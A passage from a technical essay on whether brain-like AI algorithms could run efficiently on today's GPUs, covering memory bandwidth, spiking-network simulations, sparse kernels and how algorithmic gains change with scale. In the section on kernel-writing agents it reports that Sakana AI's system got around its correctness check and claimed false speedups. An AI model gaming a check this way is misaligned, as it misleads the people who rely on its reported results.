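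Some reuse is possible within one brain. Byrnes believes the primary visual cortex contains hundreds of thousands of small columns, each handling a tiny patch of the visual field. Each column probably has to learn to detect edges for itself, whereas a program could store one edge detector and apply it to every patch, as image-recognition networks do. But the visual cortex is only 18 percent of the neocortex, and Byrnes has no equally clear account of reuse in the rest.

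The other source of reuse is running many copies of the same trained brain. Because the copies share weights, the program can batch them like a language model's users. This works well only if the copies need the same weights at the same time. With 10¹⁴ synapses, 10¹⁴ signals per second and a step every hundredth of a second, about 1 percent of synapses are active in each step. If 100 copies are thinking about different things and their active synapses are unrelated, together they need about 63 percent of the weights. Each weight fetched then serves 1.6 copies on average, rather than 100. Raising that average to 30 would take a batch of 3,000 copies. Their running totals would fill 120 terabytes, more than the weights themselves.

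The program could instead treat the network as dense and use the tensor cores to process every weight at every step. At human speed this takes the bandwidth of about 3,000 H100s, which can run 148 copies before arithmetic becomes the limit, or about 20 chips per brain. Utilization is only 0.5 percent, since 99 percent of the multiplications are by zero. With a thousandfold gain, the advantage over a transformer would be about 12-fold, which is useful but far below the 250-fold advantage calculated by assuming 10 percent utilization.

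### When each copy learns for itself

Today's language models normally keep their weights fixed while people use them. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to keep learning by updating its weights during use, and calls these updates "absolutely critical for real AGI". Initially identical copies would then diverge as each learned from its own work.

How To Scale Your Model includes an exercise in which every input in a batch has its own matrix. With 8-bit numbers, the arithmetic intensity is about 2 operations per byte regardless of batch size, because each added input requires fetching another matrix. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit and needs about 590 operations per byte to reach its peak, so utilization stays at about 0.3 percent. Storage is a bigger problem, because 148 separate brains at 100 terabytes each would fill the memory of 185,000 H100s.

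Each copy could reduce this problem by keeping a private list of the connections it has changed and sharing the rest. If it had changed 1 percent of them, the list would take about 5 terabytes, including addresses, and the program could still batch the shared part. Alternatively, the copies could pool their updates in one common set of weights, as chips do when they train a language model together. All the copies would learn from each one's experience, but no copy could keep a skill or confidential information separate from the others, and lessons from very different jobs might interfere with each other. Nobody knows whether a brain-like algorithm would work with either arrangement.

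### How much does a brain have to store?

Byrnes thinks a program could do the same job with far less data, which would make all these figures for synapse-by-synapse programs irrelevant. In his 2023 essay he estimated that an adult brain holds at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

He started from GPT-3, which he guessed could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and would still contain a hundred times as much information as any person knows about vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. A person's knowledge of such things would then take about 1 gigabyte. He judged that at least a tenth of the cortex stores it, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he noted that reaching 10 gigabytes in 25 years would mean permanently storing 100 bits every second, which seemed to him, if anything, too high.

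An RTX 4090 can read 10 gigabytes a hundred times per second, which Byrnes thought was very likely fast enough for thinking at human speed. People don't seem to search everything they know with each thought. Someone looking at a painting may not connect it with a drawing from eighth grade until a friend mentions the drawing, which suggests that most memories stay inactive until something prompts them.

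In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a commenter reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized 9,000 books nearly word for word, including telephone directories. Byrnes said the change made little difference because he had left room for error, and he kept his 75 percent odds on a single gaming PC. But an RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory and could read 100 gigabytes only ten times per second, so those odds look generous at the new limit. The change matters much less in a data center, where two H100s could hold 100 gigabytes and read it about 67 times per second.

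Jacob Cannell, whose comment put one brain at 100 gaming cards, thinks the size of the network matters most. According to his *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a single GPU from 2021 can do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized circuit but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding one brain therefore takes about 1,000 GPUs, which can then run 1,000 copies in parallel. If each brain instead needs the 10¹⁷ dense operations per second given in that comment, written a year later, 1,000 H100s would run only about ten copies. Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, started from different numbers and arrived at 960 GPUs, also because of memory. He thought the hardware might cost $50 million, which he called "a drop in the bucket" for an AI company.

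Cannell accepts that the brain's information might compress to a small size, but he objects that compact forms take more computation to use. A neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene has to run all its weights to compute a single point, while a tree or lookup table finds the answer almost directly but takes up far more space. He considers this trade-off unavoidable. Byrnes replied that if the brain were using its enormous number of synapses to save operations, it should get more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does, and he estimates that it gets less.

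Cannell's best answer is that a large network allows a system to learn a lot from little data. He estimated that the language areas of the brain learn from perhaps a hundredth as much data as GPT-3. If he is right, compressing a brain into 10 gigabytes could destroy the data efficiency that makes a brain-like algorithm attractive.

Byrnes now partly accepts this. In 2024 he wrote that he had been careless about the difference between useful stored information and storage capacity, and that he now saw why a learner needs much more capacity than it ends up using. He suggested that the cortex tracks a huge number of unlikely ideas about the world in case evidence builds up for one of them. But he guessed that this tracking matters for less than 1 percent of signals, so a program could do nearly all its thinking with a small, compressed model and consult the large one only when something surprised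 it. He also raised a new worry: "maybe memory bandwidth is a huge constraint after all?"

He had earlier guessed that if a network can shrink by 99.9 percent, programmers can probably find a way to train it at that size too. But the commenter he was answering had pointed out that mathematicians can train certain infinitely large networks without storing them, and the method is still useless for large datasets. The time it requires grows with the square of the number of training examples.

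Language models are evidence for both men's views. They show that a few hundred gigabytes can hold more facts than any person knows, in a form that GPUs process well. But training them took far more text than a person ever reads, and no existing system is both as compact as they are and as quick to learn as a person.

The disagreement matters less to the owner of a large fleet than to a small group, as long as the copies of the brain-like system share their weights. A group with a few dozen GPUs could run such a system if Byrnes is right but not if Cannell is. A company with 300,000 H100s could run roughly one brain per chip on either Byrnes's original figures or Cannell's from 2022. If each copy learns separately, however, the two views give very different totals. Each of Byrnes's brains would need 100 gigabytes of its own, which would take two chips to store, so the company could still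 run 150,000. At 100 terabytes each, it could run 240.

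## Experiments with brain-like and sparse algorithms on GPUs

Nobody can yet run an algorithm that learns as the cortex does, but researchers have run programs that place similar demands on a chip. The closest are simulations of spiking neural networks, in which model neurons exchange brief pulses called spikes. Neuroscientists write these programs to study the brain, and none of them can reason or hold a conversation. They do provide measurements of GPU performance on scattered signals like the brain's, which can be compared with the theoretical limits.

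### Simulated neurons

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2023) simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times per second.

At 7 spikes per second, the synapses carry about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ signals in each simulated second, so each GPU handled about 370 million signals per second of real time. Each GPU had a peak speed of 9 trillion operations per second. If each signal counts as one operation, a rough estimate of utilization is 0.004 percent, a tenth of the level at which a thousandfold gain breaks even.

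Scattered memory access, which Lu and colleagues blame for the gap between actual and peak speed, can't be the whole explanation. Each GPU could fetch about 31 billion scattered 32-byte blocks per second, roughly 85 times the number of signals it handled. Raising the firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second more than quadrupled the signals but less than doubled the run time. A straight line through those two results suggests that the run would have taken nearly 50 of its 65 seconds even if no neuron had fired. The whole machine also had to wait for its slowest GPU at every simulated millisecond. Better software could probably have removed some of this fixed time without new chips.

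More recent work on GPUs has used fewer chips and hasn't reached human scale. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran a randomly connected network of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 Nvidia A100s. They expect their method to fit a network the size of the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, on the German supercomputer JUPITER. JUPITER has 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), so each chip would hold about 4.2 billion synapses. The projection looks reasonable, since each A100 held 2.5 billion in two-thirds as much memory, but it covers only memory use, and a network that fits in memory may still run slowly. When Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 areas of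 a macaque's visual cortex on 32 older V100 GPUs, the simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time.

Simulators do much better when the whole network fits on one chip. A standard test is a model of one square millimeter of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lists the best result on each type of hardware. A single RTX 4090 gaming card ran the model 3.7 times faster than real time. Based on the paper's spike counts, that works out to about 3.6 billion signals per second, again about 0.004 percent of the card's peak.

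Memory is probably not the only limit here either. Programs usually simulate this model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At 3.7 times real time, the card completes each step in 27 microseconds, which is only enough time to launch about three kernels if each launch takes 8 microseconds.

Schöfmann and colleagues used Graphcore IPUs, commercial AI chips that give every core its own fast memory. Four IPUs ran the model 22.7 times faster than real time, a record. Eight IPUs reached only 15.6 times, because the added communication took more time than the extra cores saved. Per chip, the four IPUs handled only about 1.5 times as many signals as the gaming card. Hardware much better suited to scattered access therefore gave a modest gain in total work, and its main benefit was running one small network very fast.

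| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 times slower than real time |
| Macaque visual areas (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 V100s | 15 times slower |
| Square millimeter of cortex (listed by Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,000 | 300 million | 1 RTX 4090 | 3.7 times faster |
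| The same model (Schöfmann and colleagues) | 77,000 | 300 million | 4 IPUs | 22.7 times faster |

The largest recent simulation ran on ARM processors rather than GPUs. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 machines of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They report 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1.1 percent of those machines' combined peak. Most of the difference between this and the 0.004 percent figure may come from what was counted. The higher figure covers the whole simulation, including the arithmetic inside each neuron, whereas the lower one counts only signals crossing synapses. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, the GPUs reached about 1.7 percent of peak while updating synaptic currents and about 0.03 percent while delivering spikes.

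Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 21.8 percent of the original by using a more compact index and by regenerating synapse strengths when needed instead of storing them. The program can regenerate the strengths because they are random and never change. This wouldn't work in a learning system, because once learning changes a synapse's strength, the program can no longer regenerate it from a random seed and has to store it.

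### Why simulations are a pessimistic guide

A neuroscientist's simulation has to be faithful to the brain, which takes a lot of computing power. The square-millimeter test requires a program to store the strength and delay of every synapse separately, and to reproduce the firing rates and correlations of a reference simulation. Someone building a useful learner could drop any of these requirements that didn't help it learn. For example, updating neurons every millisecond instead of every tenth of a millisecond cuts the number of updates tenfold.

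A designer can also choose connections that suit the hardware. When Lu and colleagues replaced the brain's wiring with an artificial pattern that connected each small region to only two neighbors, the simulation ran much faster with the same number of neurons and synapses. They had no scientific use for such a brain, but an engineer might find that some regular pattern learns just as well as the brain's wiring.

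Byrnes goes further and expects programmers to implement what the neurons compute without simulating neurons. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he points out that silicon chips are about ten million times faster than neurons, so programmers can use long sequences of steps that would take a brain far too long. A simulation loses this advantage because it copies a method suited to slow, highly parallel parts.

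This is a strong argument about the eventual program, but it depends on programmers knowing what the neurons compute. Byrnes himself makes an exception for "the very earliest thrown-together implementations". A team that had found a learning rule by imitating cortical circuits, without fully understanding why it worked, might start with something close to a simulation. It would get the utilization measured here, and it would also need computation for learning, which these tests leave out.

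### Brain-inspired language models

Some researchers have started with a language model that already runs well on GPUs and added features inspired by the brain. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters on hundreds of GPUs made by MetaX, a Chinese company. One version of their summary describes utilization only as "at expected levels", while another gives an MFU of 23.4 percent for the smaller model. That is close to what ordinary language models achieve. In its *Research POV* (2025), Together AI, a company that rents out GPUs, puts leading training runs at about 20 percent.

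The models reach this level because they rely almost entirely on ordinary GPU operations. Pan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, an existing transformer, and replaced its attention mechanism, which compares every word with all the earlier ones. Some layers now compare each word only with nearby words, and others compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Both methods run as matrix multiplication. With an input of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the smaller model produced its first output more than 100 times sooner than an ordinary transformer would. That gain comes from the new attention mechanism, not from spikes.

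The spikes mostly serve to represent numbers. A standard model neuron accumulates input over time, leaks some of it away, and fires when it crosses a fixed threshold. Pan and colleagues removed the leak, made the threshold adjustable, and collapsed the sequence into one step, so that each neuron outputs a whole number of spikes. A GPU can multiply these counts like any other numbers. A neuromorphic chip, which imitates the brain's circuits and computes only when a spike arrives, could instead send each count as a series of separate spikes. About 69 percent of the positions in that series would be empty. GPUs can't fully exploit these gaps, but even a chip that skipped every one would save only about two-thirds of the work.

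A follow-up model, *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), has one number format for GPUs and another for neuromorphic chips. The GPU version uses 8-bit numbers that Nvidia's tensor cores can multiply, and it cut the wait for the first output by a factor of 2.5 on a 250,000-token input. The spiking version reduced power use by 46.5 percent in a simulated chip. Pan and colleagues explain that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training because each step depends on the last and an all-or-nothing spike carries too little information for stable learning.

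The first two SpikingBrain models started from Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on 18 trillion tokens. They needed only about 150 billion tokens of further training, some 2 percent of what a comparable model needs from scratch, but this saving came from reusing Qwen2.5's training, not from a better algorithm. Even with that head start, the smaller model scored 65.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 74.2 for the original Qwen2.5 model.

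These models show how far researchers will change an algorithm to suit the chips they have. The changes raised utilization from a tiny fraction of a percent to an ordinary level, but removed most of what made the neurons brain-like. Whether a true cortical algorithm would still work after similar changes depends on which details matter. If the leak or the exact timing of spikes is essential to how the cortex learns, the shortcut used here would eliminate the method's advantage.

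### From fewer operations to less time

Many proposals for more efficient AI rely on sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero. If 90 percent of a matrix is zeros, a program can in principle multiply by it with a tenth of the operations. The time this saves on a GPU depends mainly on where the zeros are.

Skipping scattered zeros on a GPU cuts the number of operations much more than it cuts the running time. *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (Gale, Zaharia and colleagues, 2020) presents kernels for matrices with zeros in arbitrary places and tests them on a V100. In one test, the sparse kernel matched the speed of ordinary dense multiplication only when 71 percent of the matrix was zeros, so it took the same time to do 29 percent of the operations. Nvidia's own sparse library needed 14 times fewer nonzero numbers than the new kernel to match dense multiplication, or about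 98 percent zeros. In complete neural networks, the new kernels gave speedups of 1.2 to 2.1 times.

Better software than Nvidia's library made a much wider range of sparse problems worthwhile on the same chip, which is encouraging for a new algorithm. But newer chips have made dense multiplication harder to beat. The best of those sparse kernels reached 27 percent of the V100's peak for 32-bit arithmetic. If a sparse program reached the same share of the H100's general-purpose peak, it would do about 18 trillion operations per second. The H100's tensor cores can do about 790 trillion on dense matrices in practice, so the sparse program would be faster only if fewer than 2.3 percent of the numbers were nonzero. With 1 percent nonzero, as in the example of a brain whose synapses are rarely active, it would do a hundredth of the operations but run only about 2.3 times as fast.

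GPUs can exploit zeros more easily when they come in large blocks, because a program can skip a whole block and treat the rest as dense. Language models already do this with a design called mixture of experts. A small part of the model selects which groups of weights, or experts, to use for each token, and the GPU skips the others. The larger SpikingBrain model uses about 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters at a time, so it skips about five-sixths of its weights while still giving the tensor cores full matrices to multiply.

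This partly answers the Thousand Brains Project's complaint about GPUs. GPUs can suit an architecture that uses few of its weights at a time if those weights come in blocks and many inputs need the same blocks. The project's own software doesn't organize weights into blocks or use the same blocks for many inputs. In 2025 the project reported that its system learned to recognize household objects with far fewer operations than a vision transformer would need. But the system runs on CPUs, and its operation count doesn't establish how fast a GPU version would be.

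### How quickly engineers raise utilization

The best-documented case of engineers tuning one algorithm for successive GPUs is FlashAttention, a series of kernels for the transformer's attention step. The obvious method builds a large table comparing each word with every other, writes it to the chip's main memory, and reads it back for the next step. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues had the GPU work on small tiles of the table in its fast internal memory, without ever writing out the full table. During training, their program repeats some of the arithmetic because that takes less time than fetching stored results.

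| Version | Year | Chip | Share of peak reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2022 | A100 | 25–40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | A100 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | 2023 | H100 | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | 2024 | H100 | up to 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | 2026 | B200 | up to 71% |

This reorganization appeared five years after the transformer, even though attention was by then among the most valuable calculations in computing. Another year of work roughly doubled the share of the A100's peak speed that the code reached. On the H100, the same code reached only about half that share, and recovering the loss took another year. On the B200, Nvidia doubled the speed of the tensor cores but not of the units that compute exponentials, which attention also needs, so programmers had to move some of the exponential calculations elsewhere on the chip.

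The fleet contains several generations of GPU as well as Google's TPUs and other designs. A team with a new algorithm would probably tune it first for whichever chip it had most of and run it less efficiently on the rest. Losing half the utilization on older chips would hardly matter to a group with a 250-fold advantage, but it could make those chips useless to a group near the break-even point.

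Tuning brought gains of a similar size in the brain simulations. Feng and colleagues made their whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast by grouping the tiny messages that carry spikes between machines into larger packets and sending some early. Golosio and colleagues made the setup of their macaque model 12 times as fast by moving it onto the GPUs, but the simulation itself only went from 16 times slower than real time to 15, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

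Gains of two or three times are valuable, but raising utilization from 0.004 percent to 10 percent would take a 2,500-fold improvement. No round of tuning described here came close to that. A program starting at 0.004 percent would need a change in the algorithm itself, such as sharing weights among many copies or replacing scattered connections with blocks.

AI systems can now do much of the tuning. Early in 2025 they were still poor at it. *KernelBench* (Ouyang et al., 2025) tested language models on 250 tasks, and the best ones matched the speed of PyTorch, the standard programming framework, less than 20 percent of the time. In May, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made an important kernel used to train Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened the model's training by 1 percent. By December, Together AI was describing language models as already useful for writing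 fast GPU kernels with human guidance. In March 2026, Nvidia researchers reported that a coding agent had worked for seven days without human help and produced attention code that outperformed FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5 percent on the B200.

The last result matters most here, because people had already spent years on that kernel. An unfamiliar algorithm would have much more room for improvement. But an agent working on attention can draw on years of published code and advice, and a new method would have little of either.

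Kernel-writing agents also need a good test of whether their code is correct. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system whose kernels it said ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside programmers soon found that some of the speedups were false, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way around the correctness check. Programmers can fix this for an ordinary kernel by calculating the right answer with slower code and comparing the results, but a new learning algorithm may not have a right answer to compare with.

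### From prototype to mature software

Byrnes guessed in 2021 that getting from "janky grad-student code" to polished software would take three to six years, based on the seven years between AlexNet and GPT-2. Some of the work done in those seven years wouldn't delay an algorithm that runs on installed GPUs, because it needs no new chip and a company could use it without textbooks or a large trained workforce. But those years also included discoveries, above all the transformer. A new paradigm might need a comparable discovery before it scaled well, and faster programming wouldn't guarantee finding one on schedule.

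Recent experience suggests that the engineering would take much less time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, moved Bun from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun runs JavaScript and had about 535,000 lines of code. If the main task after a discovery were to translate a working prototype into fast GPU code, Byrnes's three to six years would now look far too long.

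However, a rewrite of that kind is unusually easy to check. The old program already does what the new one should do, and running its tests shows within minutes whether a translated part behaves the same way. Many agents can also translate different files at once, without having to decide whether the program is a good idea.

Someone tuning a new learning algorithm can have the same advantage for part of the job. Once a slow prototype works, it can serve as the reference for a faster version. Lu and colleagues similarly ran part of their network on an ordinary processor and confirmed that the spikes came at exactly the same times over one simulated second. An agent could use such a check while combining kernels or rearranging memory, which might take days or weeks.

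The check doesn't work when the faster version is meant to behave differently. If an engineer replaces a million scattered connections with a regular pattern, or stores synapses with fewer bits, the new program won't reproduce the old one's spikes. That's fine if it still learns, but finding out takes a training run. If it learns badly, the cause could be a programming error, a poor setting, or the loss of something essential, and the three can look alike. Some failures might appear only after the system has been learning for a long time. A full-length training run could take months, so an engineer couldn't use such runs to test many changes one after another.

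Small experiments would catch many of these failures sooner, and a company with a large fleet could run thousands at once. AI agents could also propose the changes and analyze the results, but they would speed up writing each version far more than the training run needed to judge it. A prototype that already used large matrices could plausibly run well across a company's GPUs within weeks or a few months. One that ran at a few thousandths of a percent would need changes that only training could test, so a delay of a year or more is still believable.

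## Whether a gain found on small machines holds on large ones

A research group would probably discover a new algorithm on a few dozen chips and then want to run it on hundreds of thousands. If the group measures a thousandfold algorithmic gain on small models, it has to guess whether the gain would hold on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues made a similar guess when they compared transformers with LSTMs. They ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 GPUs, then extrapolated the comparison to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

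### Two loss curves

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues set this part at 1.9 and found that the rest falls steadily as training compute, C, increases:

loss − 1.9 = A ÷ C^α

On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line sloping downward with steepness α. The transformer's α was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067.

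The algorithmic gain at a given loss is the horizontal distance between the two lines. The gain is the same at every scale if the lines are parallel, and grows with scale if the new method's line is steeper. If the new method's line is shallower, the gain shrinks until the lines cross, and beyond that point the new method is worse.

Setting the two losses equal gives a gain proportional to C raised to the power 1 − (old α ÷ new α), where C is the old method's compute. For the LSTM and the transformer that power is about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The fitted lines give a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ operations and about 340 at 10²². They cross near 10¹³ operations, and the LSTM would do better with less compute than that. An H100 can do that many operations in a fraction of a second, so nobody would have chosen between the two methods on so small a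 test. But the lines for another pair of methods could cross at a size large enough that people would test below it and choose the method that does worse at scale.

The table applies these slopes to a new method with a thousandfold gain over a transformer at 10¹⁸ operations, which a small group can easily afford. The last column assumes 10 percent utilization for the new method and 40 percent for the transformer.

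| New method's line | Gain at 10¹⁸ operations | Gain at 10²⁴ | Advantage on the same chips at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper than the transformer's, as the transformer's was than the LSTM's | 1,000 | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| Parallel to the transformer's | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| As shallow as the LSTM's | 1,000 | 4.7 | 1.2 |

In the last case nearly all of the gain disappears, and one more tenfold increase would make the new method slower than a transformer on the same chips. The group could check for this by training models of several sizes and measuring the slope, but a small error in the slope produces a large error in a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

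### Which gains grew

Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated the improvement over those years at 22,000-fold. To find out where it came from, Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time. They took a small transformer, swapped its optimizer, normalization, activation function and other parts for alternatives, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM because the gains overlapped.

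They then built a transformer with components from around 2017 and trained it at a range of sizes. Its line was almost parallel to the modern transformer's, with an α of 0.089. Improvements of this kind therefore stay about the same size on larger machines.

Most of the estimated progress came from two changes whose value rises with scale. At 2023 compute levels (1.3 × 10²² operations), the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of 2.6. At 10¹⁶ operations, total progress over the same period might be only 20-fold. Using larger figures from the first version of the study, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates 21,400-fold progress from 2017 to 2025 if compute grows as it actually did, but 155-fold if compute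 stays at 10¹⁸ operations.

Small experiments have misled researchers about how to balance model size and data in large ones. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan fitted a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text, which put most of any increase into the model. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, and used this to train a model called Chinchilla. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. According to a formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, a developer following the old rule needed about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ operations, which was easy to miss, but more than 30 times as much at 10²⁵. The settings that work best for a new algorithm on a few dozen chips could be similarly wrong for a whole fleet.

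Epoch AI doubts that the LSTM comparison can support such large totals, since it means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, over which the slope might change. Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Still, other studies have found gains that depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold improvement, but Forethought cites two studies that found the gain growing with compute. One estimated it at 7-fold for 10²² operations and the other at 20-fold for 10²⁰. Forethought also cites a finding that filtering out poor training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute a model does best with no filtering.

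A gain that grows with scale would help the case for using poorly suited chips. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026. In that world, even a terrible first implementation would beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100 times instead of 1,000, because companies would be training at such a large scale. But a method that starts out worse than the transformer and improves faster with scale would look like a failure on a small machine, and a group without a large cluster might give up on it.

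Byrnes's forecasts leave much less room for surprises. If a brain-like system takes 2 × 10²² operations to train, a hundred H100s at 10 percent utilization could do it in 23 days. The discoverers could then test their method at nearly full size instead of extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have improved transformers' efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He takes this as modest evidence that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do. But his low figure is for reaching human level. Anyone who wanted to use a large fleet to train something far beyond that would again have to guess how the gain changes with scale.

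### More chips for one training run

Even if the gain holds, the group may not be able to use a whole fleet on one training run. Most neural networks learn in steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. With a batch of 1,000 examples, 1,000 chips can take one each and finish the step almost 1,000 times faster than one chip processing them one at a time, apart from the time the chips spend exchanging results.

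To use still more chips in this way, the group has to make the batch larger. A larger batch gives a more accurate average, so the program can learn in fewer steps. Beyond what engineers call the critical batch size, however, the average is already accurate enough and most of the extra examples are wasted. In a model that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, the number of steps equals the minimum possible number times 1 + (critical batch size ÷ batch size). Training takes twice the minimum number of steps at the critical size, and 1.001 times the minimum with a batch a thousand times larger. A thousand times as many chips therefore cut the training time only in half, while processing about 500 times as many examples.

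Nobody knows the critical batch size of a brain-like algorithm. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens and can use batches of millions. A learner that became competent after a few decades of experience would have much less data to divide among the chips. It might also need to understand one lesson before it could learn anything from the next.

Work that has to happen in order also limits how much extra chips can help. If 1 percent of a run is sequential, 1,000 chips finish it 91 times faster than one chip would, and no number of chips can make it more than 100 times faster. Some kinds of experience also arrive at a fixed speed. A program can play a simulated game much faster than people do, but it can't speed up a laboratory experiment or a conversation with a person.

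More compute may also be of little use without more data. DeepMind's formula for transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues use in their appendix, gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

With 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the loss is 0.341 above the unavoidable 1.69. If a developer with a thousand times as much compute increases both in equal proportion, the excess falls to 0.118. If there is no more text and the whole increase goes into a larger model, the excess falls only to 0.195, and an infinitely large model couldn't get it below 0.179. Byrnes expects that the next paradigm won't depend on training data for its abilities the way language models do. That would remove this limit, but the system would still need some kind of experience.

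Utilization can also fall with scale. Byrnes imagines a company that trains at 60 percent of peak, buys more chips, and drops to 40 percent until its engineers solve the resulting communication problems. Running larger workloads on the same chips can lower utilization even more. With long enough inputs, the original transformer needed so much memory that its utilization would have fallen almost to zero. A redesign in 2019 made longer inputs practical but gave worse results, and later redesigns recovered most of the lost quality.

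### Copies or a better mind

These limits apply much less to running a finished system, because separate copies don't have to wait for each other. With a thousand times as many chips as one copy needs, a company can run a thousand copies. Using the same chips to make a single system better is harder. On the transformer's fitted line, a thousand times as much training compute reduces the avoidable part of the loss by only 47 percent. That reduction might bring important new abilities or only small improvements, because loss doesn't directly measure what a system can do.

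A thousand copies can split up a large project, or they can all try the same hard problem. If the attempts are independent and each has a one in 1,000 chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, but this falls to 0.1 percent if each has a one in a million chance. Real copies would do worse because they share the same weaknesses, and somebody would still have to recognize the correct answer. A single system that understood the problem better might solve it on the first attempt.

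*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation would affect the economy, distinguishes between using more compute to widen the range of tasks AI can do and using it to supply more "digital workers" for tasks AI can already do. But the model uses effective compute for both, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension and misses how a gain can vary with scale. The model also leaves out the availability and quality of data. Entering a thousandfold gain into a calculation like this would immediately turn 300,000 H100e into 300 million, even if the gain had appeared only in small models and there was no data to train a larger one.

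Many copies could still change AI research quickly. If they were as good as human researchers, the company could set them to work on the scaling problems, though the copies and their experiments would compete for the same chips.

### A modern chess program at old speeds

Researchers can use chess to measure how much more a better algorithm can get out of old hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how slow a computer could be and still play that well with a modern program. Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played older programs and slowed-down versions of itself. Each slowed version could examine only a limited number of positions per game, and Hippke used old benchmarks to match each limit to the speed of a historical computer.

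Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at about 68 million instructions per second. In 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory, an ordinary desktop PC with a 486 processor could run 70 million. Hippke estimated the modern program's advantage at two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on the slower machines of the 1980s, which couldn't do much with any program.

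In a second test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke gave the older program the extra computing power. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Desktop processors had become about eight times faster over those years, enough to close 30 to 50 percent of the gap in playing strength. All the games were fast, so the ratio might differ at tournament speed.

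A newer test suggests an even larger advantage. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) describes running Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a small single-board computer, with its thinking time cut to simulate a machine that examines about 100 positions per second. Stockfish played at a rating of about 2900, narrowly outperforming a 2850-level program that examined 1.8 million positions per second. The difference in computation is smaller than the 18,000-fold difference in positions per second, because Stockfish does more work on each position.

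These results support the idea that hardware already in use can become far more valuable when someone finds a better algorithm. But they concern running a finished program. Stockfish's developers improved it by testing it on computers much faster than a 486, so the results don't show that anyone could have developed it in 1994.

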